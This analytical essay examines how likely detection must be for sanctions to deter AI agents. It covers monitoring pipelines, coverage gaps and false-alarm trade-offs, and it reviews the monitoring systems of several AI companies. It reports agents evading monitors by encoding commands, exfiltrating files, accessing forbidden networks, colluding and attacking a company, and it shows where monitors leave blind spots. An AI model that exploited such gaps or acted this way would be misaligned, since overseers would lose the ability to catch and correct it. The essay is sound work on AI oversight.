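# Detecting defection by monitored AI agents: why near-perfect rates are hard to guarantee and how real rates are estimated

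## How likely punishment must be for a sanction to deter

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, calling other services and acting on the results, mostly without a person approving each step. Some proposals for governing these agents rely on the same reasoning as fines and prison. If an agent breaks a rule, it or its owner loses more than the agent gained, so a sensible agent follows the rule. This works only if punishment is likely enough, and some of the proposals treat it as certain.

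An agent told to speed up a household's internet connection could tune the router, which is slow and may not help much, or log on to a neighbour's network with the factory password, which is quick and forbidden. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a similar story, in which a home assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself and smaller agents probe nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network.

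Logging on to the neighbour's network is a defection, which is an act by which an agent breaks a rule or agreement for some gain. A defection from a written rule is also called a violation. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on the agent, or on whoever answers for it, after establishing the defection. Establishing it requires a monitor, which is any person, model or program that examines the agent's conduct for violations. The monitor usually examines the trajectory, the full record of one agent run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The detection rate, p, is the share of all defections, seen or unseen, that end in a confirmed finding against the right party in time for a sanction, so an alarm that nobody follows up does not count.

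### The deterrence threshold

The standard model of the problem is half a century old. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility, then the offence is worth

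$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y).$$

Y appears in both terms, so a convicted offender pays f but keeps the proceeds. For a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payoff, the expression simplifies to Y − pf. If g is what the agent gains over honest conduct and S is the sanction, defection is worth g − pS on average, so the agent does worse by defecting when p exceeds g/S.

Often, though, the gain does not survive the catch. The operator throws away the result, or the platform reverses the payment. The agent then has g with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p, and defection stops paying when

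$$(1-p)\,g - pS < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{g}{g+S}.$$

The deterrence threshold is the lowest detection rate at which defection has no expected benefit, for a given gain and sanction. The formula depends on whether anyone can take the gain back. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply-chain records in which each firm posts a deposit and forfeits it for provable lies, derives the threshold for both cases and treats the one where the cheater keeps the gain as the conservative target. By the time someone proves the fraud, the counterfeit part may be installed and the payment cleared. Similarly, an operator can discard an AI agent's faked test result but cannot recall data that the agent has already sent out.

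Here are the thresholds for a shortcut worth 10 to the agent.

| Sanction S | Threshold if the caught agent forfeits the gain | Threshold if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 50% |
| 11 | 48% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | none (at 100% the agent breaks even) |
| 1 | 91% | none |
| 0.1 | 99% | none |

In the middle column, where a caught agent has to give back what it took, the odds of detection, p/(1 − p), must exceed the ratio of gain to sanction. A sanction ten times the gain therefore deters if the monitor misses fewer than ten defections in eleven, while a sanction one tenth of the gain deters only if the monitor misses fewer than one in eleven. In the right-hand column, where a caught agent keeps its gain, even perfect detection fails to deter if the sanction is no larger than the gain.

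A real agent has many opportunities to deviate, each with its own gain and chance of detection, and the penalty must be large enough to deter all of them. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) uses a "deterrence ratio", the temptation of a deviation divided by its detectability, and takes the maximum over all situations and deviations. The deviation with the largest gain does not always require the largest penalty. A shortcut that gains 10 and is detected half the time has a ratio of 20, while one that gains 2 and is detected 4% of the time has a ratio of 50 and therefore needs a larger penalty.

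### When only a near-perfect rate will do

Becker considered near-certain punishment and mostly argued against it. If deterrence were the only aim, he wrote, the authorities could raise the probability of punishment, p, close to 1, set the punishment, f, above the offender's gain, and reduce offences to almost any level they chose. But police and courts cost money. For risk-neutral offenders only the product pf matters, so a society can save on enforcement by catching fewer people and fining them more. In the limit, the cheapest policy has p close to zero and an enormous f.

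A larger fine can make up for a lower probability of punishment only while the fine can still grow. If the fine S is capped, deterrence requires a minimum p, which rises towards 100% as the cap drops below the gain from defecting. This is the main situation in which a scheme depends on near-perfect detection.

The other is where a single missed act does irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous file. The threshold compares the agent's gain with the agent's loss and leaves out the harm to everyone else. With S = 10 and g = 10, a detection rate of 60% is enough to make the agent lose on average by defecting. But an agent that miscalculates and defects anyway will go undetected 40% of the time. That is far too often when the harm is irreversible, and detection is useful only if it comes before the harm.

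Some formal work on AI institutions assumes that every defection is detected. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting saves a player one year in jail whatever the other player does. Each defection carries a penalty of λk years, where λ sets the severity and k counts all of the player's defections, so cooperation is always the better choice once λk exceeds one year. If λ is half a year, defection becomes unprofitable when k reaches three. If only one in five defections is detected (p = 0.2), the expected penalty is pλk, and k must reach eleven. Because k would then count only detected defections, reaching eleven would take about 55 defections on average.

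*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) supports sanctions by citing a simulation with a similar gap. Chica and colleagues had pricing algorithms learn in a repeated market, where they drifted into collusion, and then added a penalty to the learning rule. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But the penalty applied whenever a price rose above the market average, so the result shows only how the size of a penalty affects collusion when punishment is certain.

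### Why sanctions on AI agents may be small

An AI agent usually owns nothing, and it is unclear what it would mind losing. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Kolt adds that a good deal of the harm from agents comes from incompetence rather than motive. The threshold is irrelevant to that harm, because an agent that breaks a rule by mistake was not weighing a gain against a risk.

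Idowu and colleagues list sanctions aimed at the agent itself: negative rewards for agents that learn, loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion from a market. But a developer can easily evade these sanctions. In their example, a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction changes 1% of its parameters and deploys "Model A.1" with a clean record. If the developer gains 10 from the shortcut and loses 1 by redeploying, the effective sanction is 1, however severe the ban seems, and the threshold probability of punishment is at least 91%.

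The obvious alternative is to make the owner pay. Arbel and colleagues accept that this is often right, but owners may be outside the jurisdiction, hard to locate, or judgment-proof (too poor to pay what a court awards). Even a solvent owner who took due care may have had no way to foresee what the agent would do. Sanctioning agents directly requires identifying the right one, because penalizing another agent does not deter the one that defected. In the home network story, the small agents that probed the routers no longer exist by the time anyone asks, and nobody claims the copy that approved the connection.

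Their remedy is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, with its own property that a court can seize. The argument for expecting agents to respond is that nearly any goal requires resources, especially computing power, so losing money would leave an agent worse off even if it did not value money for its own sake. That is a reasonable but limited answer to Lemley and Casey. Kolt reports a worry from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that an agent with its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem the law of agency tries to solve. An A-corp also cannot lose more than it has, so if it has assets of 1 and could gain 10 by cheating, the chance of punishment needed to deter it is again 91%.

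Present-day agents probably do not adjust to penalties as precisely as the formulas assume. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied language models as merchants in a marketplace where customer complaints lowered a seller's reputation, with a small tolerance below which no penalty applied. A perfectly calculating merchant would lie just enough to stay within the tolerance, causing consumer harm of 0.023 on the study's scale, or 0.088 when detection fell to 30%. A language model instructed to do this far exceeded the tolerance, fabricating at rates of 0.47 to 0.77. Its reputation collapsed, but the harm it caused was still far above the predicted level.

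Ceilings on punishment can also be deliberate. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper on societies of agents, lists proportion and reversibility among the things a sanctioning institution must provide, and states that it is not calling for more punishment. There is a good case for that restraint because monitors also accuse innocent agents, but it rules out Becker's solution of monitoring less and making penalties rare and ruinous.

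### Catching one act and catching the agent eventually

A monitor that misses most defections can still be likely to detect at least one if an agent defects many times. If each defection has an independent chance p of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of n defections is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A sanction of 10 is still too small to deter an agent that gains 10 from each act. The table's 50% threshold for that case applies to the chance of catching each act, which is only 20% here. The 89% is the chance of catching at least one act in ten, so it can't be compared with that threshold. Each act is worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the agent, so ten acts are worth 60, even with an average of two catches.

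Expelling an agent the first time it is caught does not by itself change the detection rate needed to deter it. If each act is caught with probability p, an agent that defects until it is caught gets away with (1 − p)/p acts on average. With a 20% detection rate and a gain of 10 per act, that is four acts and a total gain of 40, so the agent must lose more than 40 from expulsion to be deterred. The single-act formula gives the same threshold, since 10/(10 + 40) is 20%. *ECO/CPO-DAG* holds that repeated play strengthens deterrence, which is right when an expelled agent loses honest income it would otherwise have earned, but a disposable copy has no such income to lose.

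Eventual detection deters more if the first catch prompts a review of the agent's earlier acts. If one catch cancels the gains from all ten acts and adds a single penalty of 10, the expected profit from the ten drops from 60 to about 2. An agent that planned to stop after three or four acts would still expect about 10. The review requires stored trajectories and someone willing to reread them.

The formula also assumes that each act has an independent chance of being caught. If a monitor misses an act because it has no view of the channel the agent used, it will miss the next nine for the same reason, and the chance of ever catching the agent can stay near 20%. And if ten copies defect once each, eight can go unpunished even when the chance of catching at least one is 89%.

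### Delay

A delayed penalty has less effect on an agent that discounts the future. If the delay halves the weight of a sanction of 100, the probability of punishment needed to deter defection for a gain of 10 rises from 9% to 17%, or from 10% to 20% if the agent keeps the gain. Discounting is probably the smaller problem for AI agents. During the delay, the gain may become unrecoverable, so that the strict formula applies instead of the lenient one, and the agent may keep defecting. The agent may also cease to exist, like the router-probing agents in the story, leaving only the owner to sanction.

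For humans, it is unclear in theory whether faster punishment deters more. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on criminal punishment, Nagin points out that a person always gains by putting off a fine but may rationally prefer to get a prison term over with. He also notes that researchers have studied the speed of punishment far less than its certainty or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure.

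### What the model assumes, and the evidence from human offenders

The thresholds above apply to an agent that calculates, is indifferent to risk and knows p. Becker did not think his general approach required perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, but a sharp cut-off at 50% or 91% requires something close to both. An agent that dislikes risk stops defecting at a lower detection rate, and one that likes risk stops at a higher rate. An agent that underestimates p may defect even when the actual detection rate would deter a better-informed agent.

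The best-known finding about deterrence in people is that certainty matters more than severity. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Nagin's review describes the studies behind this finding. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the threat of a short jail term worked very well when jail was imminent and nearly certain. Long sentences had much less effect. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among Californians who faced 25 years or more for another serious conviction, but tougher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida did not measurably fall at 18, when adult penalties begin. More police on the street consistently reduced crime. When the German occupiers arrested the entire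 Danish police force in 1944, street robbery immediately rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, rose less.

Becker's model can explain why the probability of punishment (p) might deter more than its severity (f). In the model, a 1% rise in p deters more than a 1% rise in f exactly when offenders prefer risk, and early estimates for seven American felonies suggested that p had the larger effect. The model also offers a second reason. An extra unit of severity adds only p to the expected penalty, so when p is tiny, longer sentences barely raise the expected penalty.

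It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI agents. Nagin attributes part of the deterrent effect of certainty to informal consequences that begin with the arrest itself, such as the censure of family and friends, and an AI agent has no obvious counterpart to those. Severity fails to deter people partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, according to an Office of Justice Programs leaflet, whereas an operator can write the penalty into an agent's instructions. Nagin himself draws a narrower and safer lesson, which is that the certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of apprehension, of prosecution given apprehension, of conviction given prosecution, and of a sanction given conviction. The evidence that certainty deters concerns almost exclusively the first of these. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, only 66% of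 offences are punished.

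## What a detection rate has to count

Nagin's chain from arrest to sanction also applies to AI agents, but it needs an earlier link: someone has to notice the offense. A burglary usually has a victim who calls the police, but an agent that copies a customer list to an outside server may leave no sign of it except in its own logs. Those logs help only if somebody kept them and ran a monitor over them.

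### Four stages between an act and a sanction

A defection adds to the detection rate, p, only if it gets through all of these stages:

1. A system records the act and passes the record to a monitor.
2. The monitor flags it.
3. A reviewer, human or automated, confirms that it was a violation.
4. Someone traces it to the right agent or operator while a sanction is still possible.

Let c be the share of defections that fall within monitored activity, and r the catch rate, which is the share of those that the monitor flags. Let k be the share of flagged defections that a reviewer confirms, and a the share of confirmed ones that someone attributes correctly and in time. Then

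$$p = c \times r \times k \times a.$$

Here is the calculation for a system that looks good at every stage.

| Stage | Success rate | Defections left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded and monitored | 99.9% | 999 |
| Flagged | 95% | 949 |
| Confirmed | 90% | 854 |
| Attributed in time | 90% | 769 |

The detection rate is 77%, so nearly a quarter of defections go unpunished. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 81%, and complete coverage would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Either perfect confirmation or perfect attribution alone would raise it to 85%. For an overall rate of 99%, four equally reliable stages would each have to succeed 99.75% of the time, failing no more than once in 400 cases.

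Each rate in the formula covers only the cases that passed the previous stage. Multiplying the rates therefore gives an exact result even if the stages aren't independent, but figures from separate tests can't simply be multiplied. A reviewer who confirms 90% of the obvious violations in a training exercise may confirm far fewer of the violations that a monitor flags in real work.

Coverage can be mismeasured in a similar way. It usually means the share of agent activity that any monitor sees, because companies can count activity, but c in the formula is the share of defections that any monitor sees. If agents complete a million runs, a monitor sees 99.9% of them, and violations occur in one in 10,000 monitored runs and one in ten unmonitored runs, then there are about 100 violations in each group and c is about 50%. The two shares are equal only when violations are equally common in monitored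 and unmonitored runs. If agents or their operators know which runs are unmonitored, there is an obvious reason for violations to be more common in those runs.

What counts as "in time" depends on the sanction. The same investigation can give a high p when the sanction is a fine on a solvent owner, and a p of zero when the sanction is withholding a payment that cleared before the investigation ended.

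Defections also come to light without the monitor, such as when a customer complains. If complaints led to sanctions for 10% of defections, independently of the monitor, they would raise the 77% to about 79%. They would add nothing if customers noticed only defections that the monitor already catches.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide the problem in much the same way. Writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test separate claims about monitoring. One is that monitors run in every internal setting where the company uses its agents. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent there, and a third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Trust has no term of its own in the formula. It affects whether a catch rate measured today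 will hold tomorrow, which is a real question when the monitor is an AI model from the same developer as the agent.

### Actions, trajectories, agents and kinds of violation

A detection rate also depends on whether one counts agents, trajectories or actions. Suppose four agents break rules in ten trajectories, through fifty separate actions, and the monitor flags fourteen of those actions.

| Unit | Number with a violation | Number with at least one correct flag | Rate |
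|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| Trajectory | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Agent | 4 | 4 | 100% |

All three rates describe the same monitor in the same week. A developer could truthfully advertise the 100% rate, but an agent deciding whether to take one more forbidden action would care about a rate closer to the 28%.

A detection rate should be counted in the same unit as the gain and the sanction. Suppose each of five forbidden actions in a trajectory gains 10, and the operator responds to any flag by cancelling the whole trajectory's proceeds and imposing a penalty of 20. The gain at stake is then 50, and the deterrence threshold is 50/70, or 71% of trajectories. Using the gain from a single action would give a threshold of 10/30, or 33%, and lead to the wrong conclusion that the 60% in the table was more than enough.

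"Agent" is the most ambiguous of the units because it can mean a model, a running copy of the model, or the account that started the copy. A monitor that eventually flags every account may still miss most of the copies, which matters if the sanction is to shut down a copy.

The most serious problem comes from averaging catch rates over different kinds of violation. Suppose that agents fake 950 test results and make 50 hidden transfers of data, and that the monitor flags every faked result and none of the transfers. Its overall catch rate is 95%, the same as in the first table. But its catch rate for transfers is zero, so no penalty that depends on the monitor will deter an agent that wants to move data out. If penalties then cut the faked results from 950 to 50 while the transfers continue, the average falls to 50% even though the monitor has not changed. Setting a sanction therefore requires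 a separate catch rate for each kind of violation that has its own gain, which is also why the "deterrence ratio" in the previous section takes a maximum over all deviations.

### AgentCity and the required stake

Some designs for agent economies put a detection probability directly into the price of taking part. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe a marketplace on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite, where agents belonging to different owners vote on how to divide up work and then bid for the tasks. Each agent posts a stake. If a panel of human adjudicators finds that it cheated, the owner can lose some of the stake. An agent has no incentive to cheat alone if

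$$P_{\text{eff}} \times s_{\min} \times \text{slash rate} > \delta \times V_m.$$

P_eff is the effective probability of detection, s_min is the smallest stake for the task, and the slash rate is the share of the stake that a caught agent forfeits. The right-hand side is the profit that the agent could extract, expressed as a fraction δ of V_m, the value of the whole mission. This is the familiar condition p > g/S for an agent that keeps its gain. It is conservative for the agent's fee, because AgentCity holds payments in escrow until it has verified the work, but escrow doesn't affect profits made elsewhere.

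The stake needed to deter cheating varies inversely with P_eff. If an agent could extract 500 from a mission worth 10,000 and the slash rate is one half, the stake must exceed 1,500 at a detection probability of two thirds and 3,000 at one third. If the designers assume two thirds but the actual probability is one tenth, an agent with 1,500 at stake expects to gain 500 by cheating and lose only 75. To deter it, the stake would have to exceed 10,000, the value of the entire mission, and few owners would post that much.

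The experiment that Ruan and Zhang describe can't have supplied P_eff, because they registered the design in advance and the entry for the main language model still reads "selection TBD". Until someone runs agents in AgentCity and counts how many defections end in a lost stake, any value of P_eff in the stake formula is an assumption about AgentCity, even if it was measured in another system. The planned simulation could help, since it assigns adversarial personas to 15% of its 200 agents. But a persona only disposes an agent to defect, so to get a detection rate the experimenters would also have to log each defection that the thirty adversarial agents commit.

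The design handles attribution well. Every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits a recorded link to a human owner, which deals with the orphaned copies that cause problems in other schemes. Recording is mostly good too. An agent must commit a cryptographic fingerprint of its audit trail before anyone evaluates its work, so it can't fabricate the trail afterwards. But a trail that left something out from the beginning would still produce a valid fingerprint.

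Ruan and Zhang measure coverage by "inspectability", the share of connections between software services that a given person can see. Putting every connection on the ledger raises inspectability to 100%, but they acknowledge that what happens inside a service remains hidden. Data that an agent copies within a service therefore may not show up anywhere.

The chance that a defecting agent is flagged depends on the task and on the offence. For outputs with one correct answer, AgentCity compares hashes, short digital fingerprints of the result. For high-value tasks, it has several agents do the same work and looks for consensus. Contested outputs go to a human. These checks examine only the output, so an agent that delivered correct work while leaking its client's documents would pass the hash comparison and agree with the other agents, and its work would not be sent to a human. A separate "Guardian"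 module might detect the leak, because it measures how far an agent departs from its own past behaviour, but it would have less evidence against an agent that had leaked documents from its first day.

The architecture also lists "three independent channels" of detection: the Guardian's alerts, a statistical test for agents that vote in suspiciously similar ways, and review by human adjudicators. If each channel caught 30% of defections and their misses were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, but if they all caught the same defections, the total would still be 30%. Separate channels may still miss the same defections, and the voting test would not help detect an offence like leaking documents. Ruan and Zhang say they do not guarantee detection of coalitions that stay below the voting test's threshold.

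### A detector that sees the whole market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions on running agents and found that they worked fairly well. Pairs of language models played two firms selling the same two goods in a Cournot market. Each round, each firm chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Models in this position tend to divide the market, with each firm taking over one good. A "governance graph", a public table, listed offences and their consequences. A program called the Oracle checked for market division, and another called the Controller issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

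The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 and ran 90 games under each regime. The average score fell from 3.1 without governance to 1.8 with it, and the share of games with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. A prompt that merely forbade collusion made no reliable difference. The accompanying theory uses much the same deterrence condition as AgentCity and defines p as the probability that visible evidence triggers enforcement within the monitoring window.

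The Oracle's task is far easier than a real monitor's. It receives the exact output of every firm, for every good, in every round, with each firm identified. Its fixed thresholds draw on two benchmarks, the output that competing firms would choose and the output of a monopolist, and the Controller deducts fines automatically. The researchers could calculate both benchmarks because they had set the demand curve and the costs. A competition authority would have to estimate costs that firms prefer to keep secret, often from late and partial data. The experiment's design therefore fixes coverage and attribution at close to 100%, so the only open question in the chain is whether the thresholds pick up the conduct.

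The study gives no catch rate even on that question. At least one enforcement action occurred in 81 of the 90 governed games, but a catch rate would require the number of collusive games or rounds and the share of them that the Oracle flagged. The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false accusations and accepted some misses in early rounds. In games with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect at about the fifth round. Firms that were caught also did not always stop, or did not stop soon enough. Twenty-two governed games still ended in the two most collusive categories. Only nine governed games had no enforcement, so at least 13 of those 22 had involved a warning or a heavier sanction.

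The probability also varies by sanction. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not colluded for enough rounds in a row. A firm that feared only suspension therefore faced a very different probability from the one it faced for fines.

Another difficulty with using the Oracle as a model for detection in general is that two of its main signals, market concentration and how far each firm specialises in one good, are also the two quantities used to calculate the collusion score. If both firms cut production of both goods by a third, prices would rise but market shares and specialisation would stay the same. The Oracle might still flag the cut, because it has another signal for firms that move in the same direction at once, but the collusion score would not change. When a detector and the final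 score share a definition of the offence, both miss whatever that definition omits. A monitor for AI agents has the same problem if its testers label violations by the monitor's own criteria.

### What OpenAI's monitoring figures describe

Monitoring of real agents has the opposite pattern, with published figures but no clear definition of the offence. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most capable models, and it received the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

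The 99.9% figure measures coverage, as the share of coding activity inside one company that is monitored. The 30-minute figure belongs to the last stage of the chain, but it measures only how quickly a case reaches a person, not how long that person takes to decide. Neither figure measures how many violations the monitor recognises or how many flags a reviewer upholds.

By October OpenAI had a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers:

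- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity.
- Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the wider history of a case and run code to examine the evidence.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation, which on sensitive workloads compares the transcript with network logs and other data before the system alerts a person.

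The probes and the reviewer flag cases, and the investigating agents help confirm them. The agents keep the human workload manageable by dismissing false alarms, but any layer that can dismiss a case can also dismiss a real violation. If the probes, the reviewer and the investigating agents each passed on 90% of the real violations that reached them, only 73% would make it through all three layers.

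OpenAI tunes the probes to flag as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return. It also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes pass on to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reason, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains it, is that the company is still working out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misconduct. If the probes flag a share q of violations, the share that reaches the reviewer is

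$$q + 0.05\,(1-q).$$

If q is 80%, a violation has an 81% chance of reaching the reviewer. A new kind of violation that the probes never recognise has only a 5% chance, and the reviewer still has to flag it. The sample therefore adds little protection and is useful mainly for estimating what the probes miss.

The sample also leaves out some of the most important traffic. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer for frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train its most advanced models by rewarding good results, and for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space, so a violation early in a long turn may go unreviewed for some time. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

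How much OpenAI monitors now depends on the model. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads of models it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, though "most" could mean 60% or 99%.

The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where these monitors were not running. This is consistent with 99.9% coverage in March, because OpenAI was counting coding traffic, which did not include the evaluations. A coverage figure describes only the activity it counts, so the figure relevant to a sanction is one measured across all the places where an agent could defect.

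A system's actual coverage can also differ from its intended coverage. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) set out to estimate how much of OpenAI's agent activity was monitored, using the company's code and documents and interviews with its staff. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison of the three companies, reports that around 10% of the Codex traffic that should have gone to a monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In the first table, reducing coverage from 99.9% to 90% would lower the overall rate from 77% to 69%, if violations were as common in the missed traffic as elsewhere. The comparison also reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. Even a perfect monitor could be expected to catch only one in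 500 violating trajectories in that traffic.

Response speed varies in the same way. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Outside frontier training, Diario TI reports, alerts reach staff only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are turned off. A forty-hour week covers 24% of all hours, so if violations were spread evenly around the clock and a response had to start within minutes, only about a quarter of flagged violations could get one. Monitoring can therefore cover all Codex traffic while the rate at the last stage is close to zero, at least for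 any sanction or intervention that depends on a prompt human response.

Companies can publish coverage and response times because they can count the requests that pass through a monitor and timestamp each alert. To calculate a catch rate, they would also need to know how many violations nobody flagged. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.

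In March OpenAI did offer something that resembles a catch rate. Its monitor had flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as cases they hadn't. This is good news, since a monitor should at least catch what staff can see for themselves. But employees report only what they notice, and they are more likely to notice an agent that deletes their files than one that quietly weakens a test.

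Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations, 100 blatant and 900 hard to spot. Employees report 40 of the blatant ones. The monitor flags all 100 blatant violations and 180 of the rest, for a total of 280. It has flagged every reported case and 240 others, but its catch rate is 28%. A monitor that flagged all 1,000 would also have flagged every reported case. The reports could support an estimate of the catch rate only if employees were as likely to notice the violations the monitor misses as the ones it catches. That is hard to believe when violations are subtle or agents take care to hide them.

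A monitor can also miss an entire kind of misconduct. OpenAI's March monitor found agents that encoded commands to get around monitoring and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI would see zero cases of sabotage whether its agents never committed any or its monitor missed every case.

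## Misses, false alarms and the rarity of violations

Many monitors give each trajectory a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and flag every trajectory that scores above a cut-off. If a violation scores 62, the monitor catches it with a cut-off of 60 and misses it with a cut-off of 65.

Lowering the cut-off raises a monitor's catch rate, but it also raises its false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent trajectories it flags. Some innocent trajectories get high scores because they resemble violations. For example, an agent that deletes log files because its user wanted more disk space can look a lot like one that is covering its tracks.

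### Choosing a cut-off

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for one monitor. It plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Random scores would produce a straight diagonal, because the monitor would flag the same share of violations as of innocent trajectories. The better the monitor, the more its curve bends towards the corner where it catches every violation and raises no false alarms. Changing the cut-off only moves the monitor along its curve, so reducing misses and false alarms together requires a better monitor or better evidence.

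How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of trajectories that contain a violation. Suppose agents complete 10 million trajectories and 100 of them contain violations. The table shows results for a hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of violations at a false alarm rate of 1%. We assume that the monitor's scores for innocent trajectories and for violations follow two bell curves of equal width.

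| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Violations flagged | Innocent trajectories flagged | Real violations among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 10,000 | 1 in 140 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 1,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.001% | 26% | 26 | 100 | 1 in 5 |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor correctly clears 99% of innocent trajectories, yet more than 99.9% of its flags are wrong. A flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a violation by 90 (the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate), but the odds before the flag are only about one to 100,000.

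Suppose that reviewers can handle only 1,000 flags. For 90 of them to be real, at most 910 can be false, so the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.009%. This monitor can't reach that rate and still catch 90% of violations. Raising the cut-off enough to produce only 1,000 flags halves the catch rate to about 45%. Even if every later stage worked perfectly, the detection rate would be below the 50% needed when an agent keeps a gain of 10 and faces a sanction of 20. Reviewing a random 1,000 of the 100,000 flags from the looser cut-off would be far worse, since they would include only about one real violation.

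The 45% assumes that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may not. Testers will also struggle to measure such a low false alarm rate. A test on 1,000 innocent trajectories would probably produce no false alarms whether the true rate was 0.009% or 0.05%, although a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 false flags in 10 million trajectories. The area under the whole ROC curve, a common summary score, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent trajectory. It is 99.5% for the monitor in the table, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

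### Filtering the flags

Anthropic faced this problem when it searched its past records for incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review. Reading one of those a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 17 years. Anthropic used its own models for the closer review, along with tools for examining what happens inside a model.

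Anthropic's routine monitoring also depends on filters. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from the company's disclosures that monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. AI models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. The filters set aside roughly 1,999 of every 2,000, and any real violation among those is missed. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a person.

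A second filter can still be much better than a stricter cut-off. If it forwards 90% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms it receives, reviewers get 81 real violations among about 1,080 flags, compared with 46 among a similar number under the strict cut-off. But to do this, it needs evidence that the first filter lacked. If both filters use the same text, they will often flag the same innocent trajectories, and the second then works like a stricter cut-off. This is why it makes sense for OpenAI to compare transcripts with network logs in its last automated layer.

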